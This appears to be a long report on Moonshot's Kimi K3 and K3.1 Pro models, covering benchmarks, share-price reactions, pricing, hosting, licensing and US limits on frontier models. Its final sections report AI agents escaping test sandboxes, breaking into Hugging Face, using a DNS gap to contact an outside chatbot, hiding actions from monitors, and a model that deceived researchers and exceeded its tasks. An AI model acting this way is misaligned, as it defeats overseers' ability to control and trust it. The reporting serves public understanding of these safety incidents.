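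The measurements suggest a gap of about three months, rather than a few weeks. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 scored 57.1 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.9 for Claude Fable 5. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, tried K3 on long coding sessions and put it level with "the best public models from Q1 2026", which makes it at least three and a half months behind. On the Progress Index, K3 was 84 days behind at launch. Three months is much less than the eight that the government's testers had found for DeepSeek in April, so Axios was right that the old estimates no longer held.

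### Shares in July

The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4 per cent on Friday 17 July. Ji and Pedone wrote that K3 had added to a sell-off in technology shares, especially those of chip makers. On 24 July 钛媒体's *杨植麟和Kimi，拿了DeepSeek的旧剧本* cited a Business Insider report that investors had sold Google and Nvidia shares after K3's release, much as they had after DeepSeek's.

It is hard to say how much of the 1.4 per cent fall K3 caused, because investors were already worried about rising spending on AI and about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers pay for each other's purchases. Even if K3 caused all of it, the fall was less than half as large as the Nasdaq's on 27 January 2025.

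Steve Hou, head of research at the data company Silicon Data, had thought K3 might do more damage than DeepSeek's R1. He told MarketWatch that if open models catch up, the leading labs have to lower their prices, which leaves less revenue to pay for data centres. By 2026 the industry had, in his words, "built a whole lot more" of them. His reasoning is plausible, but the shock on the first trading day was no bigger than R1's.

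One reason may be that the companies with the most to lose were not on the stock market. Some on Wall Street called K3 an "inflection point" that was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for everyone else (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*). Anthropic had no listed shares in July and did not file for a stock market listing until 26 October. Many companies in the index buy AI, so a strong, cheap model helps them.

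Several analysts thought the reaction was overdone. Max Weinbach of the research firm Creative Strategies told MarketWatch that K3 "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of computing. He thought OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna was better and cheaper. K3 is so large that running it well takes a rack of Nvidia's newest chips, which costs $4 million to $6 million by his figures. A company that chose K3 over a closed model would therefore still be paying for Nvidia hardware, directly or through a hosting firm. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'* (Liu, 2026) likewise reported on 21 July that analysts expected demand for computing to keep rising.

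The Decoder gave a more general version of this argument, known as the Jevons paradox, which holds that when a resource becomes more efficient to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Computing roughly followed this pattern after R1, but the effect depends on there being enough new uses at the lower price. Liu also quoted Sunil Tirumalai, a strategist at the bank UBS, who asked what would happen if Chinese models became "much better – and much cheaper". In that case, more use of AI would still benefit chip makers, but it might not benefit the American companies that sell access to closed models.

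Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supported open models. In his first post on X, on 24 July, he shared an open letter in which 25 companies, including Nvidia, asked Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia can sell chips to whoever runs K3, so the position fits its interests.

### Explanations for K3

American commentators disagreed about why a Chinese start-up with roughly 300 employees had come so close. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, blamed American immigration policy, while David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, warned about regulation at home. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, questioned why American companies were spending $1 trillion when China spent so much less, and wanted Congress to investigate.

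Khosla's explanation partly fits Moonshot's founder, Zhilin Yang, who earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh and then built his company in Beijing. But 钛媒体 mentions foreign press reports that Yang turned down Apple and Google because he was set on starting a company in China. If those reports are right, he could have worked in the United States but chose not to. His case is weak evidence about the rest of the staff, some of whom might have moved to America under easier rules.

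Researchers paid more attention to how Moonshot had used its computing power. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that export controls and the investment race are both based on the assumption that computing power determines capability. She wrote that a small lab "with taste" could make a frontier model with less of it, even if the lab could not afford to serve the model to customers. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that a talented small team had made up for much of the shortage of computing power. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China, so the shortage may have been smaller than it looked. On 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy. He credited a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and two changes to the model's design.

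Ball's post on X was the most quoted critical reaction. He had been at OpenAI for less than two weeks, according to 钛媒体, and had earlier advised the government. He called K3 a "very good model", though it used a lot of tokens, but argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they reduce what a company can earn from a frontier model and so discourage investment in the next one. He thought that if such models dominated, AI could become a public good that the state provides as infrastructure. He called this outcome "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape", a phrase also quoted in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

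Ball's argument has two steps, and the evidence for both is weak so far. R1 put the same kind of pressure on prices, but investment did not fall. Ball could reply that R1 was further behind the closed models than K3 is, and that the pressure grows as open models catch up. The step from low profits to state provision is harder to defend. Presumably Ball meant that nobody else would pay for training if the results were free. But Moonshot, a private company, already earns money from models it gives away, and in July it had more customers than it could handle.

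The Decoder noted that Ball's employer, OpenAI, has a commercial interest in closed models. The company has also released open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, so it has not always acted consistently with his objection.

Ball also wondered why the Chinese government allows such releases. In The Decoder's summary, he attributed 75 per cent of it to "strategic blindness" about the dangers of AI. He thought most of the rest was a shortage of chips for serving customers, which gives Chinese companies a reason to let others run their models. Moonshot's experience in July supports the second explanation. It stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July because demand was close to the limit of its hardware, and it published the weights eight days later. But a shortage that month can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot had already been publishing its weights for a year.

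### What people said about K3.1 Pro

The response in October was more technical. Willison, a software developer whose blog covers most new models, wrote on 23 October that no open-weight model had scored this highly against frontier models before, though he noted that this one was only "soon-to-be" open. He also gave the model his usual informal test, asking it to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. He judged the result "pretty solid", although both of the bird's legs were on the same side of the frame.

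A day later Franzen wrote that K3.1 Pro "looks to be a historic release", because it would almost certainly become the best open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights. His advice to companies was much more cautious. He saw reason to try it on software maintenance and business workflows, and for scientific teams to keep testing other models.

Moonshot's subscriptions have a usage quota, and some subscribers also complained that K3.1 Pro used it up alarmingly fast. When one asked it to review the structure of a software project, the model started five sub-agents, copies of itself that work on parts of a task, and used up a five-hour quota in just over ten minutes. On 26 October, Moonshot apologised for "unnecessary" use of quotas and gave subscribers back up to a quarter of their monthly allowance, according to an article from the magazine China Entrepreneur on 虎嗅网. It was the company's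 third apology in half a year, after similar ones for K2.6 and K3.

Some of the people the magazine interviewed were impressed all the same. An independent developer gave K3.1 Pro a design brief for a desktop program and let it work for about six hours. It found pictures, wrote the code and fixed three installation problems without help. But Neumyor, a doctoral student in Beijing who studies agents, thought Moonshot had built K3.1 Pro mainly to prove that it could, and that the company did not really want people to use it heavily.

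The leading figures of the July debate seem to have played a much smaller part in October, and the timing may have contributed. Investors had a week to hear about R1 before the shares fell. K3.1 Pro's ranking slipped within four days, when Artificial Analysis changed its index, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out five days after the weights were released. That left little time to announce that China had caught up.

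### The allegation about paid influencers

On 24 October, the day after the launch, an X user called Elshayib alleged that Moonshot was paying influencers abroad to promote Kimi and asking them not to label their posts as paid partnerships. Franzen's report that evening called this an "alleged paid influencer scandal". Moonshot had not responded by the time China Entrepreneur published its article, which 虎嗅网 carried on 30 October.

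The magazine's account does not list any payments, name any influencers who accepted, or include the text of an offer, so the claim as reported there rests on Elshayib's word. The serious part of the claim is the request for secrecy. Companies often pay for promotion, but American consumer protection rules require people who endorse a product for money to say so.

Comments from two people in the same article make the allegation more plausible but don't prove it. An investor said Moonshot marketed aggressively overseas to meet the market's expectations before its planned Hong Kong listing. Elijah, an AI hardware developer, thought the company spent rather a lot on marketing abroad.

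If the allegation is true, enthusiastic posts on X from the days around the launch are poor evidence of what users thought. It would not affect Artificial Analysis's scores, which come from running the tests, or the apology over quotas, which was not good publicity.

### The fall in shares on 5 November

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, the day after Moonshot published the weights. The fall was much larger than the one after K3, and larger than the one after R1. Because of the timing, K3.1 Pro may appear to have caused it.

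Reuters (2026) gave different causes in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*. Investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

The timing also counts against a direct link. Moonshot had announced the model's scores, prices and planned release date for the weights on 23 October. By 4 November, investors had known about K3.1 Pro for twelve days, and the release itself showed only that Moonshot had kept its promise. The model may have had an indirect influence, since strong, cheap models are one reason to doubt that AI spending will pay off, as Hou had argued about K3 in July. But a general worry about returns is not evidence that K3.1 Pro moved the market on 4 November.

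### Whether K3.1 Pro was a DeepSeek moment

The table compares the three releases. The time lags are those on the Progress Index when the weights came out.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Little-known company | Known company, but a much stronger model than many expected | Known company, same base model, 99 days after K3 |
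| Claim about cost | $5.6 million for the final training run of the base model | 40 per cent cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios | A third cheaper per token than K3, with much more computing in post-training |
| Time lag | 130 days | 95 days | 64 days |
| Shares | Nvidia down 17 per cent and the Nasdaq 3.1 per cent in a day | Nasdaq down 1.4 per cent the day after launch | Nasdaq down 5.5 per cent the day after the weights, for which Reuters gave other causes |

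If the phrase means that a Chinese open-weight model has come close to the best American models, it fits K3.1 Pro better than R1. K3.1 Pro's lag was half as long as R1's, and it also led all the models Artificial Analysis tested on one demanding coding benchmark.

It is unclear whether K3.1 Pro brought Moonshot closer to the frontier than K3 had. Both models entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place. K3 was 2.8 points behind the leader and K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind. These gaps come from different versions of the index and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that Moonshot had regained the position it held in July. In between, American companies had released better models and Artificial Analysis had made the index harder, which left K3 with a score of 44. Keeping up with a frontier that moves this fast is a considerable achievement, though less startling than reaching it for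 the first time.

After July, people should have expected another strong model from Moonshot. According to 虎嗅网, Morgan Stanley described K3 as proof of accumulated progress rather than an overnight miracle. The size of K3.1 Pro's improvement in coding was still unexpected.

The comparison with DeepSeek fails most clearly on computing requirements. R1 frightened investors because it seemed to show that a strong model needed little computing, whereas Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement to much more computing in post-training. If Moonshot is correct, AI companies have a reason to buy more chips.

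K3.1 Pro also uses more tokens than K3, which can outweigh its lower price per token. Developers who ran the same tasks on both models found that K3.1 Pro needed 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens; in one test it used about 1.44 million against 610,000. With a price per token that is a third lower, the same task would cost 7 to 60 per cent more than on K3. These measurements come from a few users, and the numbers may have improved since Moonshot promised on 26 October to reduce unnecessary sub-agents and output.

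Part of the comparison with DeepSeek still holds. At launch, K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, and anyone with the hardware could soon run it without paying Moonshot for each token. That puts pressure on what the American labs can charge, which is what Hou worried about in July. This pressure shows up in contracts and revenue over months, so a one-day fall in share prices is a poor measure of it.

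Gul argued on 28 November that watching for a Chinese company to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI may be a mistake. He wrote that three companies compete at the frontier in the United States, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, including some that nobody was watching. His best example is Meituan, a food delivery company. In June 2026 it released LongCat 2.0, a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) in July that this "would have been inconceivable in October 2022", when Washington introduced its broad controls on chip exports. If Gul is right, the next release as surprising as R1 is more likely to come from a company like Meituan than from Moonshot, which American investors now know well.

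## Price, hosting and use by American companies

An American company that wants to use K3.1 Pro can pay Moonshot for access, pay an American host that runs the published weights, or run the weights itself. The choice affects who sees its data, what it pays and whether Moonshot can cut it off.

### Where the data goes

Customers who use Moonshot AI's own service send their text to a company in Beijing. Moonshot sells access through its website, its office and coding products, and a paid API. Some of its servers may be outside China, but Moonshot controls them, and Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services when asked. An agent sends much more than the user types. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and passes the results to the model at every step, so a request to fix one bug can send Moonshot a large part of a company's code.

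When a company uses an American host, its text goes to the host's data centre, which is in the United States if the contract requires it. The host doesn't need to contact Moonshot to run the weights. Databricks, an American data and AI company, offers Kimi models this way. Its terms of use allow it to suspend customers it reasonably suspects of breaking the rules, so companies that use it still depend on a supplier, though an American one.

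Many developers use a router such as OpenRouter, an American service that forwards each request to a company running the chosen model, so the text may still end up in China. On launch day, *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed two providers for the model, Moonshot's standard service and its faster one. Until Moonshot published the weights, text sent to the model through an American router still went to Moonshot.

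A company that runs the weights on its own machines can keep its data on them. But one of the standard loading commands on Moonshot AI's download page allows code that comes with the weights to run, so a cautious company would read that code first and block the machines' internet access. An agent that can browse the web could also send data out by itself, whichever model it uses.

### Price per token and price per task

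Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Output tokens include the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Work that can wait costs 60 per cent of the standard price, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*.

In a long agent task, most of the input is text that the model has already read, because the software resends the whole history at each step. Moonshot keeps a processed copy of that history, called a cache, and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. The cache expires after five minutes by default. If an agent waits longer than that for a test to finish, the customer may have to pay full price for the history again, unless they paid to store it for an hour.

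The price of a token doesn't determine the price of a task, since K3.1 Pro uses more tokens than K3. Suppose a task takes K3 400,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, with nothing in the cache. K3 costs $3 and $15 per million, so the task costs

0.4 × $3 + 0.05 × $15 = $1.95

K3.1 Pro would do the task for $1.30 with the same number of tokens. With 1.6 times as many, the low end of the range that developers measured, the cost is

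0.64 × $2 + 0.08 × $10 = $2.08

The real averages are close to this. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists K3's cost as $2.00 per task on the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis puts K3.1 Pro's at $2.11. The K3 figure comes from version 4.3 of the index and the K3.1 Pro figure from version 4.3.2, so changes in the tests could account for a small part of the difference. K3.1 Pro is still better value than K3 because it solved many more of the tasks.

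K3.1 Pro is cheaper per task than Opus 5.5 as long as it uses fewer than twice as many tokens. The saving per task can also be larger than the difference in token price. In July, Axios reported that K3's token price was 40 per cent lower than Claude Opus 4.8's, but Artificial Analysis measured a cost per task of $0.94 for K3 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, which is 48 per cent less for K3. Other Chinese open-weight models cost far less per task, with GLM-5.2 at $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04.

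Like the scores, costs per task are only comparable within one version of the index. K3's cost per task rose from $0.94 to $2.00 after July, although Moonshot had not raised its prices. On version 5.0.1 of the index, K3.1 Pro costs $3.68 per task and takes 38.6 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis. The faster Highspeed variant costs $4.42 and takes 16.3 minutes.

Highspeed costs only 20 per cent more per task than the standard version, an extra 74 cents, and saves 22 minutes. Franzen gives its prices as $4 and $20, twice the standard ones, but cached input still costs $0.20. If the two versions use about the same number of tokens, roughly four fifths of the standard version's cost must come from charges that do not double, mainly those for rereading the cache.

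### The chips needed to run it

Moonshot runs K3.1 Pro in a 4-bit format, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. K3's files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so K3 doesn't fit. A server with eight of the newer B300 chips has a little over 2 terabytes, enough for the weights and some working space.

That is enough to start the model, but 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends for K3, can serve many users much more cheaply. To produce one token, the chips have to read the active weights from memory, about 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. With a single user, they spend most of their time reading weights and little time calculating. With many users, they can read a set of weights once and use it for several people's tokens. Mixture of experts makes this harder because different tokens use different experts,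 so the model needs many simultaneous users before the sharing helps much.

Sharing also makes the model slower for each user. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that running K3 on B300 chips costs $0.11 per million tokens when each user gets 53 tokens per second, and $0.30 at 142 tokens per second. Both figures are far below what Moonshot charges, but they assume a large cloud company that owns its chips and leave out the cost of developing the model. Still, they suggest that an American host could charge less than Moonshot and make money.

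Most other companies would lose money by running the model themselves, so privacy and control are better reasons to own the machines than saving money. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a large cloud company, so 64 of them cost about $3,470 a day. Moonshot's average price for K3.1 Pro is $1.54 per million tokens, if 70 per cent are cached input, 20 per cent new input and 10 per cent output. A company would need to use about 2.3 billion tokens a day to break even, and more if it paid normal prices for the chips.

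A free Chinese model can increase demand for Nvidia's chips, partly because companies that insist on their own cluster will probably leave some of it idle. But the net increase is smaller than the number of chips running Kimi, because a customer who moves from Opus 5.5 to a hosted copy of K3.1 Pro frees the chips that were running Opus. Unless customers also use AI more, as the Jevons paradox predicts, total demand rises only if the new setup is less efficient than the old one.

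Nvidia also competes with AMD for this business. SemiAnalysis calculates that running K3 on AMD's MI355X chip costs $0.048 to $0.15 per million tokens, at speeds where Nvidia's B300 costs $0.12 to $0.30. A host choosing chips only on running costs would buy from AMD, at least for this model. But many hosts already have Nvidia hardware and software written for it, so they may not switch.

### The licence

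Moonshot has made its licences stricter as its models have improved. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence. The ordinary MIT licence allows almost any use, but Moonshot added one condition, quoted by Willison, that required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" in its interface.

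K3's licence no longer has MIT in its name, and it requires large businesses that offer the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnected puts the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue and calls it "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models are above it. K2's threshold was twelve times as high, and a company that crossed it only had to give credit.

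This clause lets Moonshot ask companies that host K3 for a share of their revenue, or turn them down, which protects its own paid service from competitors that didn't pay to train the model. It also means most American hosting depends on a contract with a Chinese company, and would be vulnerable if the US government restricted such dealings. The clause doesn't affect a company that runs K3 for its own staff.

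K3.1 Pro has its own licence, listed on the download page as "kimi-k3.1-pro". A host with an agreement for K3 therefore can't assume that agreement covers K3.1 Pro.

### How much Americans use Kimi

OpenRouter is the most common source for market shares because it publishes the number of tokens that pass through its marketplace. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models had averaged about 13 per cent of weekly tokens over the previous year. Their share was as low as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. These figures predate K3 and cover users worldwide.

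These figures are also a poor guide to use by large companies, which often buy directly from a developer or through their usual cloud provider. Measuring share by tokens favours models that use more of them, so Kimi's share can grow without any new customers when users move from K3 to K3.1 Pro. Cheap models would have a much smaller share if it were measured in dollars.

The best-known American product based on Kimi is Composer 2, a coding model launched in March 2026 by Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor. Cursor built it by further training the weights of Kimi K2.5. The company did not mention Kimi in its announcement, and acknowledged the connection only after a user found the name in the software. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot said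 the use was authorised through a commercial partnership with the American host Fireworks AI.

Programmers who used Composer 2 were using Chinese weights, mostly without knowing it, and their requests would not appear in any count of requests to models called Kimi. No one knows how much American use is hidden in this way. Composer 2 was unusual, since few companies can afford that much additional training.

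Developers can easily try a Kimi model and switch back, so high usage in one month is weak evidence of lasting adoption. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach describes keeping Anthropic's coding tool and all his settings while having OpenRouter send the requests to K3 instead of Claude. His first impression was that K3 was very slow. A developer with this setup can return to Claude by changing a setting.

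Customers of Moonshot's service can also lose a model they rely on. Moonshot stopped offering the K2 series to new users on 31 October and plans to retire it by the end of December 2026. Companies that run the K2 weights themselves, or pay a host that does, can keep using the models.

### Amazon's Ergo and other American open-weight models

American companies that want open weights without a Chinese supplier have more choice than they did in July. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, that month and has since released the Inkling 2 series. Meta and Nvidia also have open-weight models. The strongest American one is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026), so at 4 bits per parameter it would fit easily on a single eight-chip server.

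Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on three of its own private tests and nine public ones. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores are better. Amazon took a few of the scores from public leaderboards.

| Test | Type | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (software engineering) | Amazon's own | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon's own | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
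| Code Quality | Amazon's own | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Public | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 |
| DeepSWE | Public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Public | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |

Ergo beat K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones, and it trailed by a substantial 17 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Amazon considers its private tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training, which does rule out memorised answers. But the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, and Amazon presumably trained Ergo for such work, so outside customers may not see the same advantage.

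Both open-weight models do much worse against Opus 5.5 on the private tests. K3.1 Pro is almost 7 points ahead of Opus on DeepSWE but 27 points behind it on AI SWE. This fits the earlier finding that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models, though the two tests may also differ in difficulty.

Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, according to 杨 (2026), in *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo，比 Kimi K3.1 Pro 更快更便宜*. Those prices are 50 and 70 per cent lower than K3.1 Pro's. Yet on AI SWE, Amazon found that Ergo cost $1.41 per task and K3.1 Pro $1.58, a saving of only 11 per cent. If Amazon used list prices, Ergo probably uses two to three times as many tokens, unless its discount on cached input is much smaller. The speeds also suggest that Ergo uses more tokens. It produces over 400 tokens per second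 on Bedrock, about five times as many as K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's service, but its average task still took 14.3 minutes, compared with 21.7 for K3.1 Pro.

Failed attempts also cost money, so the cost per solved task is the cost per task divided by the success rate. That comes to about $2.16 for Ergo and $2.70 for K3.1 Pro, which makes Ergo 20 per cent cheaper. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3.1 Pro succeeds far more often, it could easily be the cheaper model.

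Arena ranks agents by how real users' sessions go, so its ranking depends less on a developer's choice of tests. In early November, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. A month later, EconoTimes reported that Ergo ranked fourth among open-weight models and 32nd overall, just four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small. An American company that avoids Chinese models for legal or security reasons therefore gives up some quality on agent tasks, but much less than it would have in the summer.

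## How access to the strongest American models is restricted

In 2026, American companies and the US government limited frontier models through access restrictions and through pauses or delays. An access restriction controls who may use a model, when, or for what, while the developer's own research can continue. A pause or delay stops some of that research, and customers may not notice it. The difference matters when comparing American developers with Moonshot, because only a pause slows work on the next model.

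### Limits that companies place on customers

Anthropic offers its most capable generation of models in two versions. Only partners it has approved can use Mythos, while anyone can pay to use Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. The main worry is hacking, because a model that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as the software's owners. Anthropic therefore gives the owners a head start. It has set no end date for this restriction and was still introducing models in such pairs in November.

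OpenAI grades its models for dangerous abilities, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released GPT-6 Astra to the public the same month. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported that both companies were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others.

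The public versions have two main protections against misuse. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and a separate program, called a filter, reads the conversation and blocks dangerous material that the model would otherwise produce. A user can sometimes get past these protections with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. The protections can also wrongly block a security engineer who is testing their own company's system. These limits are permanent, but most customers rarely run into them.

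Companies also block accounts and whole regions. OpenAI began cutting off developers in China in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't sell there either, and in September 2025 it barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve. It cited security, but also said these companies could use its models to advance their own AI, for example through distillation. This is one of the few American restrictions openly meant to hold back Chinese competitors.

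### The order that took Fable 5 offline

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. According to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026), it was narrower than many in Washington had expected. The order set out plans for a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on software flaws. It also included plans for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release.

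The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The law journal Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

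A report from Amazon that someone could jailbreak the model apparently triggered the decision, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The newsletter called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. The administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so Transformer could not tell whether safety was the real motive.

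The legal basis was also weak. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But Anthropic's customers receive only answers, not the weights, and an answer doesn't exist until they ask for it. The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access of this kind is not a release of technology, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

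The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items. The Biden administration had planned a category for model weights, but in May 2025 Trump's officials dropped the rule that contained it.

The weakness of the legal case did little to help Anthropic in practice, because a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than 19 days. A new model is most valuable in its first weeks, before competitors release something better.

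### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Before Fable 5 returned, the government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that officials could approve access customer by customer, Stan reported on 26 June in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that day that the models would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The stated reason was again security. By mid-July analysts were comparing Kimi K3 with GPT-5.6 Luna on price and quality, so the limited phase probably lasted three weeks at most.

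Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis published on 13 October, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

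Conner argues that the result is in practice a licensing system, which requires permission before a sale and penalises selling without it. The framework lets the government object before a model is released, and the June order showed that the government could remove a model afterwards. A company that skips the voluntary step therefore risks having its model removed. Just Security is probably right that a court would strike down a compulsory permit scheme without a statute, but no court will rule on one if every company prefers to cooperate.

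There is little evidence of how the system works now, because both known cases date from June, before the framework existed. Since August, Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra without a repeat of the June withdrawal. This could mean the companies are doing what the government wants, or that the government is asking for very little.

The framework may also miss some models. Officials might decide which models to review by setting a threshold for the computing used in training, which they can measure in advance. Tech Policy Press warns that a developer can stay below such a threshold and still make a model much more capable through post-training. If the rule counted only pre-training, an American developer that improved a model the way Moonshot improved K3 might avoid review.

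### OpenAI's pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot publishes its weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for new safeguards: this incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking.

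OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and put its largest training run on hold. A new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This is a lasting reduction of about a sixth in how much of that work the same chips can do. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the August rules, the system had to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the run.

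The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. An agent working on an information-retrieval task had tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to contact a public chatbot outside the sandbox. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the source of this account, adds that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a human reviewer received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided to begin a new training run rather than restart the affected one. ChatGPT and the company's paid developer service kept working normally.

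During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its own defences before it resumed training, which now runs without live internet access.

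Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes when they published their findings in October.

Some of the rules introduced in these months have no end date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the risks before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, every OpenAI model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company can now stop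 a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was finished or nearly finished. It had planned to launch the model in October, but in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported the cancellation on 29 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. In November, OpenAI described the decision more mildly, listing GPT-6.1 Astra among models it had held back because they needed more time to meet its safety standards. Customers got the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, that same month.

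### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. But a month later, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry had to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. By then Anthropic had disclosed that its models had escaped from external test environments. According to Qianlong, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

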